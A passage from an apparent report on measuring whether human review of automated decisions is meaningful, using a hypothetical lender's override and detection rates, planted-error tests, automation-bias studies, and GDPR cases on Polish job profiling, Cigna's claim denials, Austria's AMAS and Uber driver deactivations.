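The lender can take the override rate and the time per case from its logs, but for the other two measures it has to know which outputs were wrong. This is difficult in lending because the lender will never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can instead count a refusal as wrong if its own policy, applied to all the relevant facts, would have led to a loan.

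The reviewer overturned 3 of the 300 proposed refusals, an override rate of 1%. That rate alone doesn't show how accurate the review was. If only those 3 refusals were wrong, the review was perfect. If 30 were wrong, the reviewer caught at most 10% of them, and none if the 3 reversals were themselves mistakes.

| What happened to the 300 files | Wrong refusals | Rightly overturned | Wrongly overturned | Override rate | Detection rate | Wrongful-override rate |
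|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors, all caught | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Many errors, few caught | 30 | 3 | 0 | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| Many errors, wrong files overturned | 30 | 0 | 3 | 1% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Reviewer picks 30 files at random | 30 | 3 | 27 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Reviewer picks 30 files carefully | 30 | 27 | 3 | 10% | 90% | 1.1% |

The measures are connected. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and w the wrongful-override rate, then:

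override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × w

The lender's logs supply only the override rate, the left-hand side of the equation. An estimate of e, the share of refusals that are wrong, helps a little. If e is 10% and the override rate is 1%, then d, the share of wrong outputs the reviewer changes, is at most 10%. Knowing both d and w, the share of right outputs the reviewer changes, is more useful. If the two are equal, the reviewer does no better than someone choosing at random which outputs to change.

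The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. If one reviewer never overrides the system while colleagues with similar files override it in 4% of cases, somebody should read that reviewer's files.

Time per case is better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. A reviewer who confirms a refusal in two seconds has not read three months of bank statements, but one who takes 20 minutes may have read them carefully or spent the time on something else. The spread of times also matters. Spending 90 seconds on every file suggests a routine, whereas spending 30 seconds on most files and ten minutes on a few may mean that the reviewer slows down for the doubtful ones.

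### Planting known errors in the queue

The Dutch authority's 2025 draft suggests a form of mystery shopping, in which the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether assessors notice. If the lender inserts 50 files with proposed refusals it knows are wrong, and the reviewer overturns 6, the detection rate is 12%.

Fifty files is a small sample, so chance may have affected the result. The Wilson method, a standard way of allowing for chance in a percentage, gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 24%. If 30 of an ordinary day's refusals were wrong, the reviewer could expect to catch between 2 and 7, leaving at least 23 applicants wrongly refused a loan. The test is precise enough to show that the review is poor, but not to show whether a training course has raised the catch rate from 12% to 18%. With 10 files and 1 catch, the interval would run from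 about 2% to 40%, and with 200 files and 24 catches, from about 8% to 17%.

The result also depends on which errors the lender plants. A reviewer is more likely to spot an income with a misplaced comma than a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, so a lender that plants only obvious errors will overestimate how many errors its reviewer catches. Refusals that the lender reversed after a complaint would make good test files, once it has changed the names and dates.

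The test would be fairer if the lender inserted five files a day for ten days. Inserting all 50 on one day would cut the reviewer's time from 90 seconds a file to 77 and make errors unusually common, which might put the reviewer on guard. Reviewers should know that the lender runs such tests, but not which files are tests. The lender should also include some refusals it knows are correct. If the reviewer overturned 6 out of 50 of those too, the 12% detection rate would be no better than chance.

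Planted errors can only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of. To look for others, the lender could ask experienced loan officers to redo a random sample of the refusals that the reviewer confirmed, without seeing the score. At 12 minutes a file, 100 files would take 20 hours. If the officers found 9 wrong refusals, the lender could estimate that about 27 of the 297 confirmed refusals were wrong, with a 95% range of roughly 14 to 48. If the reviewer's 3 reversals were right, the reviewer caught about 10% of the wrong refusals, and probably between 6% and 17%. The officers can make mistakes too, so two of them should ideally read each file independently.

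The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also recommends counting complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. The counts take little effort to collect and may reveal problems that no test covered, but a low count is weak evidence of good decisions because many people don't complain.

### Poland's 0.58%

Polish job centres used a profiling system that staff rarely overrode, and its override rate is one of the clearest available. The system used 24 questions to place each unemployed person in one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Most people in the third profile were offered no support.

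Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed the computer's profile in 0.58% of cases, yet 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. These figures are compatible because a counsellor who profiled 234 people, the average caseload in 2014, would have changed one or two profiles at the 0.58% rate.

Besides fearing ministry checks, counsellors had practical reasons to leave a profile unchanged. They had to type a justification for any change, and they had little time to form their own view. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

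All this suggests weak review, but nobody can convert the 0.58% override rate into a detection rate without knowing how many profiles were wrong. Some of the changes may not have been corrections. The ministry's training material told counsellors they could change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers, which invited them to act on suspicion.

The figure also misses much of the counsellors' influence. They decided how to explain each question and which of the fixed answers fitted what the person had told them. One question, about what made it hard to take up work, had 22 possible answers, but homelessness was not among them, so some counsellors chose "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for homeless people. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automated score would have been. *When a Human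 Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a later article based on interviews, documents and statistics, describes staff who were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it.

A person can shape the result while the override rate stays close to zero. In Poland, this influence gave unemployed people little protection, because they could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked or appeal against the profile. At the lender, a reviewer might change an applicant's income until the score passes the cut-off, and the log would show no override. To detect this, the lender would need to record changes to inputs as well as outputs.

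### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known figure for time per case comes from American health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), software that the insurer Cigna uses to check certain claims after treatment. The software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is not, a company doctor signs off on the denial.

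Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in that period. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

ProPublica also traced one denial through its appeals. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test, and a second company doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. A single case cannot show how often the system was wrong, and neither would appeals, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

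Cigna Healthcare (2023) responded that the media had misrepresented the process. It described the process as software that matches codes, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. In a fuller statement, Cigna Healthcare said that it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically paid 94% of the claims checked, and that PxDx denials were less than 1% of all its claims. It added that doctors could resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code.

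These figures help show how many people the process could harm, but not how well the doctors reviewed claims, because the 94% are claims the software approved by itself, like the lender's 700 automatic approvals. Cigna addressed the review more directly in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document it filed jointly with patients who were suing it. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, without giving another, and said its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

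How much time a doctor needs depends on what the doctor must decide. Checking that two codes do not match takes a moment, and the software has already done it. Deciding whether a particular patient needed a test may require the patient's records, which former employees said the doctors did not see. Even an average of 12 seconds, ten times the reported figure, would leave little time to open a medical file.

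The patients' lawsuit, which began in July 2023, is still undecided. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let two of the three claims continue for some of the patients. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that an algorithm could not make that decision even if a medical director "pushes the button", and doubted that a doctor could even oversee the algorithm in 1.2 seconds. At that stage the court had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so it made no finding about how long the reviews took. It also found that PxDx had not been used on three of the six patients' claims.

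By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the patients to apply for class-action status and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. If the case reaches trial, the court may get better evidence of what the doctors did with each claim.

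### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Neither the Polish nor the Cigna figures include a detection rate. Researchers can measure one more easily in experiments, because they decide which advice is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan on six written cases, for which they could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their diagnostic accuracy scores averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received error-free advice. The sample was small, but all the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which included evaluating its output critically.

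In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with a system that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant, so asking reviewers whether they trust a system is no substitute for testing whether it influences them.

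Automation bias can mean deferring to an algorithm more than to a person, or simply deferring to it too much, and studies that seem to disagree may be measuring different things. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared how readily people in the Netherlands followed advice from an algorithm and identical advice from a human expert when other information contradicted it. They found no extra deference to the algorithm in three studies, which had 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants. Participants could still have been bad at catching errors, because people who defer too much to experts and algorithms alike would produce the same result.

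Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second study did find "selective adherence", in which participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more alert to the danger. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and civil servants may differ from the public in other ways.

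Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 46%.

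Reviewers at work sometimes do better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. They had other information about the families, whereas the lender's reviewer would have only the score on the screen.

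### Which remedies helped

Giving reviewers an explanation of the output has had mixed results in reducing overreliance. Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. They found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the answer substantially easier to check.

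For the lender, this suggests that "low income stability" is a poor explanation, because the reviewer would have to search the bank statements to test it. A link to the month with the missing salary would let the reviewer see within seconds whether the applicant was on parental leave. But loan decisions, unlike mazes, often have no single right answer, so the lender should test the new screen with planted errors before relying on it.

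In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before they see an AI's advice. They gave 199 people a nutrition task. Some had to make their own decision first, some had to wait for the advice, and others had to ask for it. These methods, known as cognitive forcing, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a lender that chose its screen by asking reviewers which they preferred could easily pick the less effective one.

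There is less evidence on training. Twenty hours of training did not make the Pakistani doctors immune, but it may still have helped, since the study had no untrained group for comparison. In the recruitment experiment, participants who took a test of their unconscious associations before screening candidates were 13% more likely to choose people who did not fit a racial stereotype about the job. The test improved one kind of decision, but it may not help a reviewer notice an error such as a misplaced comma.

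### When overrides make decisions worse

Review can increase the number of wrong decisions even when the override rate is high, which may reassure a regulator or manager worried about rubber-stamping. Suppose 30 of the lender's 300 daily refusals are wrong, and the reviewer starts overturning 60 refusals a day. The reviewer catches 24 of the 30 wrong refusals, a high detection rate of 80%, but also wrongly approves 36 of the other 270 applicants. Wrong outcomes rise from 30 a day to 42, made up of 6 wrong refusals and 36 wrong loans.

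Whether that is worse depends on how much harm each mistake does. A wrong refusal may prevent someone from repairing the car they need for work, while a wrong loan may leave a borrower with debts they cannot repay. A lender that sets a target for overrides would never have to compare these harms, and its reviewers could meet the target by overriding decisions at random.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information the algorithm lacked.

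Overrides can also add bias. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that assessors may have prejudices that an algorithm does not. These could affect a review through selective adherence, where a reviewer questions the system when it refuses someone who seems respectable but accepts its output when it refuses someone they already distrust. The lender should therefore compare detection and wrongful-override rates across groups of applicants. For example, if 15 of the 30 wrong refusals concerned people born abroad, the reviewer's 24 catches might be 11 of those 15 (73%) and 13 of the other 15 (87%). A gap that size in one day's files could easily be chance, so the lender would need to combine many days' results before drawing a conclusion about the reviewer.

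## Who must prove human involvement, and with what evidence

The lender's detection rate and review times will help a refused applicant only if somebody makes the lender disclose them. The applicant has a refusal letter, but the lender has the logs and the reviewer's notes, and the reviewer works there. If nobody can establish what happened, the side with the burden of proof loses. Which side has that burden depends on whether the case is a regulator's investigation, a civil claim, or judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully.

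Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the accountability duty, makes the controller responsible for following the data protection principles, including lawfulness, and requires it to be able to show that it does. Article 24 requires the controller to take measures to ensure and demonstrate compliance with the whole regulation. A lender that relies on a reviewer to stay outside Article 22 should therefore be able to show what that reviewer does. But neither article settles what a court should do when the evidence is inconclusive.

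### When a regulator investigates

A regulator can open a case without a complaint, and Article 58 entitles it to all the information it needs from the controller. The regulator has to identify the decisions it is examining and explain why they may be solely automated. The controller then has to show that they are not. A lender has not shown this if it can produce only a policy under which a person decides every case, and it may have breached the accountability duty even if the regulator cannot reconstruct any particular refusal. However, the regulator would normally have to prove that the lender made prohibited decisions before fining it for them.

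The UK regulator's 2026 recruitment review found that many employers mislabelled automated decisions as decision support, which is why regulators should not rely on an organisation's own description. More than 30 employers took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy. A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations On The Use Of Automated Decision-making* (2026) adds that many employers had either not completed an impact assessment before using candidates' data or had written one that did too little to address the risks. The assessment should have recorded the human's role from the start.

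The ICO responded by setting out what it expects of employers, including genuine human involvement, a way for candidates to contest decisions, and proper impact assessments. It also planned to update its recruitment guidance during 2026. Because the employers volunteered for the review, we can't tell from it how common the problem is across the UK, though employers with something to hide were probably less likely to take part.

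The ICO published an impact assessment for the new draft guidance in the same month. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and "checking" could mean looking at one output in a hundred.

The assessment also reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large firms, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment review undermines that inference, because if employers often misdescribe automated decisions as decision support, the 1% figure is probably too low.

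### When a person sues

Claimants in a civil court normally have to assert and prove the facts their claim depends on. Under Article 22, those facts are that a decision was made, that it was solely automated and that it affected them significantly. A claim for compensation also requires proof of harm. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, confirmed this for non-material harm in *Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2025), a case about an unlawful negative report to SCHUFA.

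The accountability duty can move part of this burden to the controller. In December 2023, in a case about data stolen from the Bulgarian tax agency, the CJEU held that a controller facing a compensation claim must prove that its security measures were appropriate. The same reasoning would support making a lender prove that its review was meaningful, although the ruling did not address human involvement. Some national courts have already expected such proof. An Amsterdam court, for example, found that Uber had not shown its staff's role to be more than symbolic.

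German courts have disagreed about claims against credit agencies. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court heard a claim from a woman who had been refused small consumer loans by several banks. The agency argued that she had to prove each bank had relied decisively on the agency's score, and added that its contracts forbade customers to process the score automatically.

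The court presumed that businesses which pay for scores rely on them decisively, and left it to the agency to rebut this. It also treated a bad score as prima facie proof that a bank had refused the loan without further checks, because an individual check would be highly unusual in mass lending. The agency offered no evidence of how its customers made their decisions. The claimant still had to show that each bank had refused her a specific loan, and the judge believed her account after going through the agency's list of enquiries with her. The court awarded her €3,000. Her evidence of harm was largely her own testimony that she felt like an outcast.

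Another regional court, in Bamberg, had reasoned similarly a month earlier. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the court inferred that the score was decisive from the score's commercial use and from letters the banks had sent.

Appeal courts have been less generous to claimants. OLG Nürnberg (2025) placed the burden on the affected person. German courts sometimes require the better-informed side to describe facts its opponent cannot know, but the Nuremberg judges saw no reason to do so, because the agency knew no more than the claimant about how the banks decided. OLG München rejected a claim in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) because the claimant had not described a decision that rested decisively on the score.

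OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) went further and held that creating or sending a score is not enough if a third party then decides on its own responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA ruling, where a bank also made the final decision, unless "own responsibility" means a genuinely independent assessment. All three appeal courts gave provisional views in orders to the parties, not final judgments.

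The hypothetical lender could not rely on the Nuremberg court's reasoning, because the lender knows exactly how its own reviewer works. If an applicant gave a plausible account of an automated refusal, a court could reasonably require the lender to describe the review in detail, and could accept the applicant's account if the lender declined to do so.

### What the right of access can uncover

People can try to obtain evidence before they sue. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to a copy of their data and, if Article 22 covers the decision, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what that information must contain.

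A mobile phone operator refused the claimant, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that the agency had neither sufficiently explained the assessment's logic nor justified withholding it. The agency gave her no further information, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough. The information CK did have suggested that she was creditworthy, so she still could not tell why the operator had refused her.

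The CJEU held that the claimant was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. Two months later, LG Bayreuth ordered a similar explanation, requiring the agency to state, for each piece of data it had used, what the score would have been without it.

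In a March 2025 circular, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) concluded that the ruling sets a high standard. It expected that a general description of credit scoring would not be enough and wanted the explanation to address the person's own case.

A controller that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the controller's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see, as Stibbe's *CJEU confirms “right of explanation” in battle between trade secrets and algorithmic transparency* describes. This prevents the controller from judging its own claim to secrecy, but an applicant who is not shown everything has to rely on the regulator or judge to notice any errors in the rest.

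The right of access is also less useful for finding out what a reviewer did. An explanation of the score's logic can show that an income figure was wrong, but not whether anyone opened the bank statements. A copy of the applicant's data may include the reviewer's notes about them, but it probably won't show how often the reviewer overrides the score, because that figure concerns hundreds of other people.

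A bigger obstacle is that applicants may have to prove that a decision was automated before they receive the information that would help them prove it. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court considered the case of a man who had asked a credit agency about its logic. A mail-order company had requested his score in April 2019, and a lower court found it enough that such a company could automatically refuse a payment method after a bad report. The higher court overturned that judgment on 11 June 2026, holding that a mere possibility was not enough and that the lower court should have established a specific decision and its effect on him.

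Under this approach, a lender can answer a request by saying that its reviewer made the decision, so Article 22 does not apply. The applicant's best response is usually to complain to the regulator, which can demand the records needed to test that answer. If an outside agency supplied the score, the complaint can name both companies. In a case decided by the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), a complainant represented by the privacy organisation noyb named both the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. The regulator can then compare the agency's account of the score with the other company's account of how the score was used.

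### When a court reviews a public body

A person who seeks judicial review must identify the decision and say why it was unlawful. Countries differ on who must then supply the facts. In England, the claimant has the burden of proof, but the public body owes the court a duty of candour, which requires it to explain fully and honestly how it reached its decision. Austrian administrative courts investigate the facts themselves. Some courts elsewhere start by presuming that an official considered the whole file, which makes a claim much harder to prove.

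The GDPR's accountability duty also applies to public bodies. If an agency cannot describe its officials' role in a decision, the claimant has a good argument, but not every court will automatically shift the burden of proof to the agency. The long dispute over Austria's job-seeker scoring system shows how much depends on what judges accept as proof. Although that case began with a regulator's ban rather than an individual's claim, the courts faced the same question about human involvement.

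### The Austrian job-seeker case

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing its scoring system, AMAS, in 2016. AMAS estimated a person's chance of finding work from data including age group, gender, education, health impairments, care duties and career history, then placed them in a group with high, medium or low prospects. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the lowest group could still use 90–95% of support measures but not expensive specialist training. A counsellor had to discuss the result with the job seeker and made the final classification.

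The service planned to make AMAS compulsory for counsellors from 1 January 2021. In August 2020, the data protection authority banned AMAS from that date unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to counsellors, but argued that the guidelines did not bind the service and that nobody could check whether counsellors followed them. It could not rule out that some counsellors would simply adopt the score, especially as appointments had become shorter.

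The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on 18 December 2020. It found that the guidelines were binding, that they clearly required counsellors to decide for themselves, and that the service had trained its staff accordingly. In its view, whether counsellors would follow the rules in practice was a separate question from whether the system was lawful.

The regulator appealed, and the higher court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, set that judgment aside in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. The court accepted that existing law allowed the service to process the data to assess job prospects. But it held that the score itself would be an automated decision if it decisively determined a person's group, even though counsellors had the final say. Instructions and training might show that counsellors did not rely exclusively on the score, but it could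 still be decisive.

The lower court had not established which other factors counsellors considered or how much weight they gave them, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof told it to hold an oral hearing. These facts mattered because the law governing the employment service contained no exception that would permit AMAS if Article 22 applied.

The Dutch regulator's draft tool appears to cite this ruling as the source of a duty to train reviewers. If so, it overstates the ruling, because the judges did not establish such a duty. They treated the training as evidence, but it did not settle the main question.

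On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service again, this time with more evidence. PPC Land reports that counsellors always interviewed the job seeker first and were trained to consider matters AMAS did not cover, such as motivation, housing and debt. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check it, and AMAS could not overwrite their corrections. The service also monitored those corrections so that it could intervene if counsellors routinely accepted the score. The court concluded that counsellors were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score when their own assessment differed.

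The regulator had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court found no indications that counsellors would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. The controls gave this finding a stronger basis than the first judgment's reliance on instructions and training, because monitoring can reveal whether staff follow their instructions. But the existence of a monitoring system is weaker evidence than its results, and the reported findings include neither an override rate nor a sample of counsellors' files. Polish counsellors also had the final say, but they hardly ever overrode the algorithm.

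AMAS never became compulsory, so nobody could measure how counsellors would have used it nationwide. The court's finding of "no indications" of reliance may therefore reflect a lack of data as much as good practice. Under the accountability duty, such gaps should normally count against the controller.

Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but that the regulator could still attempt an extraordinary one. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* describes the ban as finally annulled. The victory had little practical value because the service had deleted all its AMAS data and development work in autumn 2020, losing most of an investment of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the system.

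### Which evidence carries the most weight

The kinds of evidence below are listed from weakest to strongest, based on how directly each shows what the reviewer did. This order is a judgement, as no statute ranks the evidence of human involvement.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and job titles | The organisation intended a person to decide | Staff may not follow the policy |
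| Training records | The reviewer learned how to question the score | The reviewer may not have used the training |
| Access logs | Which documents the reviewer opened, and when | Opening a document is not the same as reading it |
| Case notes | Why the reviewer reached this decision | Standard phrases, or notes written afterwards |
| Override data and test results | Whether reviewers regularly correct the system | They do not show what happened in one case |
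| Witness accounts that match the records | How the reviewer worked, under questioning | Poor memory, or loyalty to the employer |

Testimony should rank much lower as evidence when it contradicts the records or has none to support it. The lender's reviewer handles 300 files a day and is unlikely to remember one from last spring. Former employees may speak more freely about targets and pressure, though some will have grievances.

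Weak evidence of human involvement can still be decisive against the organisation. An access log can prove that the reviewer never opened an applicant's bank statements, even though it cannot prove that a reviewer who opened them read them. Case notes are persuasive when they mention something the score did not include, but a note such as "Refused, score below 500" is consistent with either a careful review or no review.

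Override data can't show how carefully a reviewer read a particular file. A reviewer with an excellent detection rate may have rushed it, and a poor reviewer may have read it properly. The case notes and log therefore matter most when someone contests a single refusal. A regulator considering a ban on the whole process would give more weight to the rates, because notes on one file don't show how reviewers perform overall.

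### A file for one contested refusal

Suppose an applicant with a score of 480, against a cut-off of 500, complains that nobody considered her application. To show that someone did, the lender would need:

- **The material before the reviewer.** The application, bank statements and credit report as they stood that day, and a copy of what the screen displayed.
- **The score.** Its main factors, the version of the software and what the system proposed.
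- **The access log.** For example, the reviewer opened the file at 10:02, the statements at 10:04 and the credit report at 10:08, and decided at 10:14.
- **The reviewer's note.** "Salary is regular, but a new car loan leaves €90 a month; our policy requires €200."
- **Proof of authority.** A record that the reviewer could approve a loan of this size without asking a manager.
- **Proof of competence.** Training on lending policy and on this version of the score.
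- **The wider pattern.** The reviewer's caseload that day, and override and detection rates for the surrounding months.
- **The time of the refusal.** The system's record that it sent the letter after 10:14.

The lender should store any later review separately, because a careful reconsideration in June cannot prove that a person considered the application in May. If the reviewer adds an explanation after the complaint, the note should show the date it was written. The lender needs these records for as long as an applicant could bring a claim, but it cannot keep them indefinitely because they contain personal data about both the applicant and the reviewer.

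The lender can explain the score to the applicant and give her the notes about her, while showing the reviewer's performance data and any trade secrets only to the regulator or court.

With its present staffing, the lender could not honestly produce this file. Its log would probably show that the reviewer never opened the bank statements. In that case, the lender would do better to treat the refusal as solely automated and check whether an exception applies than to offer a job description as evidence of human involvement.

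## Deactivated drivers and couriers: why the rulings conflict

Like the lender's refused applicant, a driver who loses access to a ride-hailing app cannot see what the company's staff did, even though the company says they made the decision. Several disputes of this kind reached Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and the outcomes look inconsistent. In 2021 a court accepted that Uber's staff had genuinely decided to deactivate four drivers. In 2023 an appeal court accepted this for only one of the four, and in 2026 the Dutch data protection authority found no human involvement in other Uber deactivations. These bodies did not all examine the same step of the process, and they had very different evidence.

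### The Amsterdam rulings of 2021

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided two cases against Uber and one against Ola. In one of the Uber cases, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber told the court that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated the facts using internal protocols and its own experience. Uber said the team could deactivate an account only if two members agreed. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court held on the basis of this description that there had been meaningful human intervention.

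The court never tested the description. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers did not contest this one. The scholars called the case clear-cut because a team had taken the decisions. That assessment now looks too generous, since two people can rubber-stamp a fraud signal as easily as one.

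The same court reached the opposite result in a separate case that Uber did not defend. It held that Uber's decisions to dismiss the drivers could count as solely automated, and ordered the company to restore their accounts within a week and pay €3,536.89 in costs. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) dates the order to 14 April 2021. A Dutch court grants an undefended claim unless it finds the claim unlawful or unfounded, so these drivers did not have to prove how Uber's team worked.

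Uber won one case because the drivers said nothing about its review process, and lost another because it did not describe that process to the court. Neither ruling is good evidence of how carefully Uber's staff reviewed files.

The Ola case concerned deductions that Ola's system automatically imposed on drivers when it classified a ride as invalid. The court found that these deductions significantly affected drivers because they changed what drivers were owed under their agreement with Ola. It ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could check whether the deductions were correct. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a court in Europe had recognised a right to such an explanation.

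The drivers lost their challenges to Ola's other systems, including its earnings profile, detection of irregularities and allocation of trips, and to Uber's matching of drivers with passengers. In each case the court thought they had not shown a significant effect. A driver who cannot show such an effect can lose even if nobody at the company looked at the decision.

### The fraud software and the two-person team

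The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments, one for each of the March cases. The fullest account of the deactivation appeal is *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

Uber said that software called ERAF used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of the operational risk team then made the final decision. Under the team's protocols, they were to analyse other facts and circumstances, as well as the software's information, to confirm or rule out fraud.

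On paper, this satisfies the Working Party's 2018 test rather well, since the reviewers could reject the signal and had instructions to look beyond it. But the appeal court asked what they had done in these four cases. For three of the drivers, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decision. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. Their deactivation messages did not say what they had done wrong.

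WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary on a labour-law website, adds that the team worked in Kraków. It also says that Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which its staff had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and based their decision on that conversation. Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers, says in its press release *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) that the reviewers' qualifications were also unclear.

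The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation used by Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who had advised the drivers' lawyer. The drivers' supporters later said the court had found the reviews to be nothing more than symbolic, but its reasoning depended on what Uber had failed to show. Uber would therefore have lost even if its reviewers in Kraków had been conscientious but left no record of their work.

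Uber's requirement of two signatures did not help its case, and a second signature may prevent few errors. Suppose one reviewer wrongly confirms 9 of every 10 mistaken fraud signals. Two such reviewers working independently would both confirm about 8 of the 10. If the second reviewer sees the first one's conclusion and goes along with it, the figure stays at 9. Uber would have needed to show that its second reviewer sometimes disagreed.

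### The driver who had an interview

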